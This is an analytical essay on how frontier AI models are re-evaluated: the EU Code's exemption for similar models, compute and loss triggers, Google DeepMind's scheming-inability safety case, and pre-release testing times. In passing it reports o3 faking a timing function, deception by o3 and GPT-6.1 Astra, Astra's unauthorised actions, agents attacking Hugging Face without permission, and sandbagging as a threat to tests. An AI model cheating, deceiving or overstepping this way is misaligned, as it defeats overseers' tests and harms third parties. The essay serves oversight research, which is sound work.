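A benchmark of hacking skill can show that a sibling is a worse hacker, but not whether it is more inclined to cheat, deceive its users or resist correction. The hundred copies of BERT showed how much models with nearly equal scores can differ in other ways. Under the wording in the web copies, capability benchmarks are enough to meet the benchmark condition. The PDF copy also allows a benchmark of inclinations, if the developer considers one relevant.

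The condition on known differences covers inclinations, but a developer can only know about the ones that somebody has measured. Outside evaluators might find an inclination that the developer missed, but the exemption removes their testing. The problem is greatest for loss of control, where the harm depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

Lower capability reduces the problem by limiting how much harm a badly inclined model can cause, so a weak sibling with bad inclinations may still be safer than a stronger model without them. The developer's own evaluations also help, because they must examine inclinations and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour even if the model qualifies for the exemption. A careful developer could measure cheating and deception in both models and treat a higher rate in the sibling as a reason to refuse the exemption.

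### Can an exempted model become a reference?

The Code doesn't expressly state whether an exempted model can serve as the reference for a later one. If it can, a long chain of models could depend on a single outside evaluation.

A model released after July 2025 must have completed "the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" to become a reference. On a lenient reading, Medium has done so for biological weapons, because the process includes outside evaluation only for models that aren't exempt, and Medium completed everything that applied to it. On a strict reading it has not, because the clause about a reference that loses its standing refers to the exempted parts as parts of the full process. The strict reading seems better. It also fits the Code's instruction to interpret its provisions in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, since a chain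 of exemptions serves that purpose poorly.

Small increases could also add up, as with updates to the lung-scan program. If each model is allowed to score 1 point higher than the one before, the tenth successor could score 10 points above the model that outsiders tested, unless the developer compares every successor with that model.

Even the first model in the chain may lack an outside evaluation. If a developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none, it can go ahead without one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A model approved this way appears to meet the conditions for a reference, so a new model could be exempted from outside testing based on its similarity to a model that outsiders never tested.

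### How long an evaluation should take

The Code requires developers to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, correct errors in them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days, about four weeks, as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is a guideline rather than a fixed minimum, and it applies to outside evaluators and the developer's own staff.

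The exemption may save less time than it seems to, because the developer's own team still has to test Medium and Small, and outside evaluators could have worked during the same four weeks. The developer mainly avoids the work of finding evaluators, agreeing terms and giving them secure access. But if it would otherwise have brought in outside evaluators only after its own team had finished, the exemption could bring the release forward by about a month.

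Several other deadlines apply before and after release:

| Event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| It notifies the Commission of a new model | Confirm its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages risk, within four weeks and at least two weeks before release |
| It releases the model | Give the AI Office the risk report by then, or up to 15 business days later if the office considers it to be acting in good faith |
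| It changes the model in a way that requires an updated report | Finish the new assessment and the update before the change reaches the market |
| Something else makes an update necessary | Finish the update within a reasonable time |
| It confirms an updated report | Give the AI Office access within five business days |
| Six months pass | Update the reports on its most capable models |
| Twelve months pass | Review the framework |

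A developer that uses the 15-day delay must immediately send an interim report with its reasons for release and any developments that change the wider risk picture. The interim report doesn't have to include the evaluation results or the justification for treating a model as similarly safe. A developer could release Small under the exemption and explain up to three weeks later why Small qualified. Until then, Small probably couldn't serve as a reference for another model, because the AI Office must receive Small's full report first.

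The deadlines are much shorter after a serious incident. Once the developer learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

### What requires a new assessment

A developer has to repeat the full process and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. It need not repeat the parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

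- A condition that the developer itself had listed in the report as one that would undermine its case has come about.
- The model's capabilities, inclinations or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or other companies have built it into different products.
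- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New findings or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

These re-evaluation triggers are much like those in the British defence procedures. The last example is especially important for language models because a new test, such as the one that revealed Gemini 3.1 Pro's control over its written reasoning, could require a fresh assessment even if the developer had changed nothing.

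Most of the examples depend on the word "materially", which the developer is the first to interpret. Companies have also written their own triggers, some of them numerical.

The six-monthly update catches gradual changes that no single trigger would catch. The developer can skip it if the model's capabilities, inclinations and affordances haven't changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. A company that replaces its best model every few months may rarely have to write these updates.

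### Who checks the developer's judgement

Evaluators knew about the exemption from the start. The nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, included a section on similarly safe or safer models in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers. But outsiders may not notice when a company uses the exemption, because the company sends its justification to the AI Office and no longer has to publish a summary. If the clinic's message sorter ran on such a model, the clinic would have less public information about that model's risks than about those of its larger sibling.

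The AI Office has since asked about two of the duties that the exemption removes, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) lists both among the subjects of the office's first formal requests for information, which it dates to 29 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The Commission has not named the recipients. If any of them relied on the exemption, the office should learn from their answers how they justified it.

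Some companies' frameworks also rely on comparison in "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer go further because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the office insisted at a July 2026 meeting with signatories that developers use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The rule for similar models is stricter in one respect, because a developer can't use a competitor's model as the reference unless it knows that model well enough.

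Critics of the wider regime object that it leaves too much to developers. In *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the research organisation GovAI argues that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and formats differ so much. It also says companies pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, in which selected users may get a model under different conditions from the public. For the exemption, these programmes matter more than the differences between companies, because a developer will usually compare two of its own models using the same tests. If Medium's vetted users got a version with fewer safeguards than any version of Large, the developer would have to compare that version separately.

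Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Applied to the exemption, it could show which benchmarks a developer chose, how large a margin it left and which differences it dismissed as immaterial. The AI Office can already demand much of this information, because the Code requires developers to record their key decisions and hand over the record on request.

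## When AI developers examine a model again: compute triggers, periodic reviews and a safety case for Gemini

Before the European Code existed, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a voluntary framework for managing the risks of its most capable models, with a rule for when to test again. The early rules were numerical and required new tests once a developer had scaled up its models by a certain factor. All three later moved to rules that depend more on judgement.

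### How a compute trigger works

The early rules used a measure called effective compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods, which can produce a better model from the same number of operations. It is the compute an older method would have needed to produce an equally good model.

A developer can estimate it from pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how poor its predictions are. Suppose a developer has trained four models by its old method, with these results:

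| Training operations | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁵ | 2.00 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.95 |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.90 |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.85 |

The developer has fully tested only the smallest model, which used 10²⁵ operations. It then trains a new model by a better method, using 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and gets a loss of 1.90. The old method would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ operations to reach that loss. The new model's effective compute is therefore four times the tested model's, with a factor of two from extra operations and another factor of two from the better method. If the rule requires new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, the developer must now test again. It would not have to if the rule counted only operations, which have doubled.

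Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of how fast effective compute might grow. If operations and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. If progress then doubles, so that two years' worth fits into one, it grows 81-fold. The time to reach a trigger of k at a yearly growth of g is ln k / ln g years, which gives these waiting times for the companies' early rules:

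| Developer and date of the rule | Trigger | At 9-fold growth a year | At 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2-fold | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4-fold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Unlike a fixed date, a compute trigger therefore brings the next tests forward when development speeds up. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned new tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. At either of these growth rates, the three months would have passed first, so the compute trigger would rarely have determined when tests took place.

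### Anthropic's move from multiples to periodic reports

The first version of Anthropic's policy combined the fourfold trigger with a safety buffer. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level at which its abilities would become dangerous. If a model passes with that buffer and is tested again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, it is still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

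In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such buffers with its techniques. It relied on rough predictions instead. Without a known buffer, nobody can say whether it is safe to wait for a fourfold increase before testing again.

Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, and found that the three-month interval led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval to six months. It also dropped the requirement to use tests specified in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. Anthropic instead had to argue that each model was far enough from the dangerous level.

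That argument became harder to make as models improved. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

Version 3.0 rewrote the policy later that month. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, no multiple of compute requires a new assessment. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly available models, and internal ones that it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must also publish an analysis of a single model between reports in two situations:

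- It releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks, from misalignment or from automated research, significantly beyond those of the models already analysed. It then has 30 days.

Assessment is therefore both periodic and per model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the Risk Reports supplement the capability tests and model cards that accompany each release. The overall judgement, which covers safeguards, monitoring and whether the benefits justify the risk, has become periodic. Anthropic can also assess similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping, though the policy has no equivalent of the European conditions for calling two models similar.

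Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows how evidence carries over from earlier models to new ones under this arrangement. Its misalignment analysis concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and a separate section covers the others. It argues, in part, that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and inclinations could change suddenly with scale, which would undercut that claim.

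A report may describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so the latest full picture can be seven months old just before the next report is due. The August report's cut-off was 15 July, and Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. The analyses between reports shorten the gap, but for public releases they are required only when capability rises a lot. A new model that is no more capable than the last one but cheats more often would not require an analysis, so Anthropic would have to catch that change in its release tests.

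### The rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do serious harm without further protection, and places an alert threshold below each one. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level too.

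This in effect approves a whole class of models from a test of one. It works if capability cannot rise from the alert threshold to the critical level in a single interval, so the gap between the two serves the same purpose as Anthropic's sixfold buffer and is just as hard to establish. The framework's September 2025 version also requires an assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

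OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every new frontier model the company plans to release, as well as smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers changes in how people can use a model, such as releasing its weights, that mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. A compute trigger would miss these changes because the model itself stays the same.

OpenAI divides the testing into two levels. Automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, use few enough resources to be run on many versions of a model. Each has an indicator threshold, a score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level. Deep dives are slower studies that can include experts trying to misuse the model, work by outside evaluators and laboratory experiments. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the automated results and can ask for a deep dive.

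Running deep dives only on versions that automated tests flag can greatly reduce the number of deep dives. Suppose a developer produces 50 versions in a year, two of which are dangerous, and the tests flag 90% of dangerous versions and 10% of harmless ones. The developer would carry out about seven deep dives instead of 50. But if the tests miss each dangerous version independently, there would be a 19% chance that at least one dangerous version never got a deep dive. Since the tests determine which versions are studied closely, someone has to check the tests now and then by running a deep dive on a version that passed.

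### What compute and loss fail to register

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, tested the idea behind compute triggers against the company's records in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

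That is a serious problem for any rule that counts only operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives another example, citing an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than its predecessor. A rule based on pretraining operations would have required no new tests of GPT-5. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that international agreements which rely on monitoring large computing clusters would miss dangerous models for the same reason. A commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the largest may well have used more compute.

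Effective compute includes algorithmic progress by definition, so Kaplan's finding does not refute the rule that Anthropic adopted in 2023. But effective compute is hard to measure. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. Pretraining loss is fixed before that stage begins, so it does not reflect this progress.

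IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

If OpenAI had tested GPT-4o and then waited for the loss to fall substantially before testing again, it would have tested GPT-4.5 but skipped o1 and o3, although both were more capable. Similarly, between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 130 to 140 while the loss hardly changed.

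The time limits in the early policies covered part of this gap, but how much a model can change in a fixed time varies. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis published by METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop that used to take six months now takes about 26 days. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the figures don't translate directly into dangerous abilities, but a six-month interval chosen in 2024 allows far more change in 2026.

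### What else could serve as the trigger

OpenAI's chief scientist still favours a measure based on loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing loss. They would agree on common limits and stay below each one until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses Pachocki sees in the measure. Developers measure perplexity on different texts, it doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it leaves out gains from later training. Perplexity also has a floor, but nobody knows where it is, and close to it a small improvement may mean a large gain in ability.

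Kaplan adds that developers could game the number once limits depended on it. They might also do less pretraining and more reinforcement learning, which can encourage reward hacking. He would combine benchmark scores after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and reports from outside auditors working inside the company.

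For capability, a combined benchmark score seems the better trigger, since it would have picked out both o1 and o3. Loss is available earlier, during training, and Kaplan considers it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer could use loss to plan the tests and the benchmark score to decide whether the old results still apply. Every version would still need separate tests for changes in inclination, which is practical when the tests are automatic.

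The pace of progress can also be a trigger. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for capabilities to advance at twice the earlier rate, if the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. If Anthropic redacts important information from the public version of a Risk Report that covers a model beyond this threshold, an outside reviewer must examine the report, and Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days.

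In November 2026 METR published a study of progress inside Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the study's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings and promised the company's own analysis of where it stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

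A range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether progress has doubled, and the cause of the speed-up is even harder to measure. Anthropic has revised its definition of the threshold twice since February, in April and July, and acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to apply. This kind of trigger signals that the whole situation has changed, but a company and its evaluators can disagree for months about whether it has been reached.

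### Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

None of these measures registers a change in where a developer uses a model or what it connects the model to. A safety case ought to state those things, and one that Google DeepMind published in May 2025 shows how much depends on them. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if the model had aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

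- To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled people, and also situational awareness, a basic understanding of its own circumstances.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tasks designed to call for them.

Arguing that a model lacks the ability to do harm avoids the harder job of proving that it has good intentions. The case also seems stronger because the model would need two abilities, stealth and awareness. If a reader is 90% sure that it lacks each one, and the two doubts are unrelated, the chance that it has both is only 1%. But the doubts are probably related, because a model that deliberately did badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging, would have spoiled both sets of results. The chance could then be as high as 10%. Engineers met the same problem when they assumed that separately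 written programs would fail independently.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case from outside Google DeepMind. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. They had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified the case's main claim before they began and could comment on a draft at the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on published documents.

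Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. They then checked the case's scope and logic, listed ways the model could cause harm, and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases arguing that the system was not safe, because authors tend to look for support for their own conclusions.

Their most basic finding was that the case did not define the system it covered. "The model" could mean the trained network alone or the network together with tools, long-term memory and filters. Test results from a model without memory or tools may be of little use in judging one that has both. The intended setting, "internal deployment", could mean some researchers at Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The case also did not describe who would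 oversee the model's work.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Ordinary controls failed in both cases, even though nobody was hiding anything. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss falls short of the billion dollars that the reviewers adopted as one mark of severe harm. Still, CrowdStrike shows that a single change by someone with the right access can do enormous damage, which weakens the assumption that normal oversight would stop all but the most skilled saboteur.

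The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities on the tasks in question, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. The tests of awareness covered a narrow range, and the safety case contained no proof that the model had not been sandbagging.

Some of the criticism may be too strict. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. They consider the gaps typical of the field and praise the company for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. The company may also hold documents that the reviewers never saw. By contrast, when METR reviewed part of an Anthropic Risk Report, it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two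 dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

### How long a safety case stays true

The Gemini safety case was meant to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers object that nothing measurable marked the end of that period. The case relied on the model lacking the ability to plan and to understand its situation, but the company was working to improve both abilities in its models because users want them.

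A three-month review takes up most of the four months that the safety case lasts. If those four months ran from publication in May 2025, they ended in September, more than seven months before the review appeared on 27 April 2026. Barrett and colleagues suggest that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, but they leave open whether a full review could be much faster.

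Their remedy is to maintain the safety case for as long as the system is in use, as aviation, rail and nuclear operators do. They ask for three additions, which for a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro might look like this:

| Addition | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Validity boundary | The case covers this version, which 200 named researchers use to write code, without memory between sessions |
| Re-evaluation trigger | A new version, tool or group of users, a stealth score above a stated limit, or an attempt by the model to avoid monitoring |
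| Monitoring | Staff log unusual behaviour and near misses, and revise the estimate of risk each month |

With conditions like these, giving the model a long-term memory would reopen the safety case the same day, regardless of any change in its compute or benchmark scores. A reviewer could then start with the parts of the argument that the memory affects. But someone has to keep the record accurate, and a company that updates its tools every week would reopen the case every week unless it wrote the triggers carefully.

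### Do methods from safety engineering suit frontier AI?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of what makes the method work. Researchers justify the method by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record supports using it for AI only if the techniques behind it are used too. In those industries, work on the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Frontier AI developers mostly write theirs after the model is finished, to argue that tests found nothing alarming.

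They compare this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because test flights ended without a crash. For a language model, such decisions could include removing material about weapons from the training data, or rejecting a design that performs better but hides its reasoning. A safety case could record these choices and the reasons for them.

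Other AI researchers doubt the value of safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing them harms developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one convincing case, after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues answer that both criticisms describe bad safety cases, and that British defence practice requires work on safety to continue until equipment leaves service.

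That is a fair reply about the standard, but the Gemini case suggests that the critics have a point about how it is applied. Google DeepMind listed important weaknesses in its own argument and still expected the conclusion to hold in the near future, without estimating how much risk those weaknesses left. A good engineering process would have caught this omission, and so would an outside reader, which is why the reviewers emphasize independent review so strongly.

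Some engineering methods transfer more easily to AI because they don't require the developer to understand how the model works inside. These include defining the system, naming its users, recording changes and stating what would reopen the assessment. Numerical targets are much harder. Barrett and colleagues criticise the Gemini case for giving neither a quantitative risk target nor a figure for the remaining risk, both of which a case of this importance would include in other industries. But nobody yet has the data to calculate how often a model would sabotage its developer, and it would be worse to make up a figure than to admit that it is missing.

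The two camps also differ over how much a company's organisation should count as evidence. Feakins and colleagues read an AI safety agenda by Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments from training and safety culture matter only for systems of low capability. They argue that a safe organisation is needed more as capability grows, because people understand the systems less well and the possible harm is greater. Barrett and colleagues also reject a safety case built on product tests alone. British defence guidance ranks evidence about the product above evidence about the process, but that ranking depends on product tests being able to settle the question, and so far they cannot settle whether a model is scheming.

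## How long frontier models were studied before release, 2023 to 2026

Outside reviewers spent three months on the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have released several frontier models after studying them for far less time. They rarely publish the date a new model was first ready to test, so some of the best-known figures come from employees and testers who spoke to newspapers.

### Testing times for individual models

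| Model | Time for study before release | Basis | Who tested it and what they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Six months | Press report | OpenAI's testers; the report gives no findings |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024) | About a week | Press report | OpenAI's staff, who finished the tests on a compressed timetable |
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | Days for some testers, three weeks for METR | Press report for the days, METR's evaluation for the three weeks | METR: cheating in 1 to 2% of test cases. Apollo Research: deception in several invented scenarios |
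| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | 24 hours before wide internal use on 24 February; partners had it in April; no general release | Company documents | Anthropic, government bodies and other outside groups: the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 9 June 2026) | No figure for this model; its release came 15 weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began | Company documents | Anthropic: a low level of misbehaviour, similar to Claude Opus 4.8. Early customers also ran tests |
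| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Planned for October, shelved on 28 September | Company statement | OpenAI: more deception than in its predecessor, and actions that users had not authorised |
| Gemini 4 series (Google, four models, October and November 2026) | No figure reported | None | Gray Swan: attackers rarely succeeded with prompt injection against two of the models |

The fall from six months to days comes from The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report. People involved in the testing said it had become less thorough and that they lacked resources. OpenAI had also promised to test specially trained versions of its models for dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but according to the newspaper, the company had done so only with older, less capable models. Johannes Heidecke, then head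 of safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

The one-week figure for GPT-4o comes from a Washington Post story, retold in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and one employee said, "We basically failed at the process." A spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners. A member of the team that tests for catastrophic risks said the team had completed every test, but that the compressed timetable was not the best way to work.

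The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that METR had three weeks with the model before release, not just days. In one speed test, o3 replaced the function that measures time so that its program appeared to run extremely fast. Cheating as common as this doesn't take long to find. If a model cheats in 1% of attempts, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

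The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies the model, says that early signs during training pointed to unusually strong abilities. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour alignment review before opening the model to wide internal use, which it had never done for a model before. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own computer systems. jc-aiwiki, a set of online notes, describes about 12 light assessments that ran in parallel during the review, including a replay of a week of real requests from inside the company and a check for whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

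Anthropic learned more by using the model afterwards. Late in the evaluation, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and rely too much on monitoring the model's written reasoning. Fable 5 came out 15 weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began, but this interval isn't a measure of how long Fable 5 was studied, because Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 as one of two configurations of a new model. The other, Mythos 5, has fewer safeguards.

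### Where the weeks go

A study of a new model involves several kinds of work, some of which can be done at the same time. The next table shows a hypothetical four-week study, the length the European Code suggests for most evaluations.

| Step | Working days | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Build or adapt the tests | 4 | Before the model exists, using its predecessor for practice |
| Run the automated tests | 1 | When the tests and a testable model are ready |
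| Grade the results | 3 | When results arrive |
| Hold trials with people | 10 | When the tests and a testable model are ready |
| Repair faults | 4 | When the testers have reported them |
| Test the repaired model | 2 | When the repair is complete |

Done one after another, these steps would take 24 working days. Running and grading the automated tests during the trials with people would cut the total to 20 days (4 + 10 + 4 + 2). Doubling the number of automated trials would then not delay the release, because running and grading them would take 8 days instead of 4, still less than the 10 days for the trials with people. Building the tests before the model is ready would save 4 days.

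The number of trials rarely determines how long a study takes, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. At two minutes each, 100 copies finish them in 10 hours. For a rate below 1 in a million, 1,000 copies need about four days, whereas RAND's hundred cars would have needed 12.5 years for their test. An eight-hour task takes at least eight hours however many copies are running, but 1,000 copies can complete 3,000 such tasks in a day.

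Grading can take longer than running the tests, because people have to read the replies that an AI grader flags. At one false alarm per 1,000 replies, 3 million trials would produce 3,000 false alarms, and five people spending ten minutes on each would need two and a half weeks to read them.

Trials with people are harder to speed up. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. If the task takes a participant two weeks, the trial takes at least two weeks, however many people take part. Anthropic uses such trials in its risk assessments, along with attempts by outside experts to misuse the model.

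Building tests also gets harder as models improve. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they could no longer measure its limits. The company relied more on trends and staff reports, and it acknowledges that the trends are very noisy and the reports subjective. New tests could replace some of this guesswork, but somebody has to design them and check that they work.

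Some of the longest delays of 2026 were for repairs. During a cybersecurity test that summer, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without permission. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

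GPT-6.1 Astra needed repairs to the model itself. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. By early December OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. If OpenAI built it from the shelved model, the repairs and new tests took less than ten weeks.

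A repair can also create a new fault. OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but the model also went beyond what users had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-offs in safety and alignment. If persistence and overstepping are linked, testing only persistence would have shown the improvement and missed the new fault. A retest therefore has to look for new problems as well as check the original fault.

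Developers can save time by testing checkpoints, unfinished versions of a model, while training continues. A former OpenAI employee called relying on these tests bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Anthropic also tests several versions during training, but the results in the Mythos Preview card come from the final version unless the company notes otherwise. Checkpoint tests are useful for finding problems early, but a developer that cites them as evidence about the finished model has to show that later training didn't change the behaviour tested. Repeating the automated tests on the finished model takes only a day or so.

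### A new model every two weeks, a study of four weeks

Suppose a developer has a new model ready every two weeks and wants to study each one for four weeks. This pace is realistic. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026.

With a single team of testers, models queue for testing. After a year, the team would have just finished testing the thirteenth model, which had been ready since week 24. The developer can avoid the queue by overlapping the studies, reusing evidence from one model for the next, or releasing fewer models.

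| Week in which the study ends | Model 1 (ready in week 0) | Model 2 (week 2) | Model 3 (week 4) | Model 4 (week 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team, full studies | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Two teams, overlapping studies | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| One team, one-week studies of models 2 to 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| One team, release of every second model | 4 | No release | 8 | No release |

Overlapping studies keep the releases two weeks apart, with each model released four weeks after it was ready. This requires twice as many testers, including outside experts who may be hard to find. It also assumes the developer can deal with late findings. When the study of model 1 ends in week 4, model 2 is halfway through its study and model 3 has just finished training. A faulty training environment could have affected all three.

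A developer that carries evidence over from one model to the next gives one model a full study and examines the next three for a week each. One team can keep up with this schedule, starting its next full study with model 5 in week 8. Anthropic did something similar when it released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It based this decision on a somewhat uncertain judgement about the new model's abilities. METR also tested the new model, so Anthropic did not rely on the older evidence alone.

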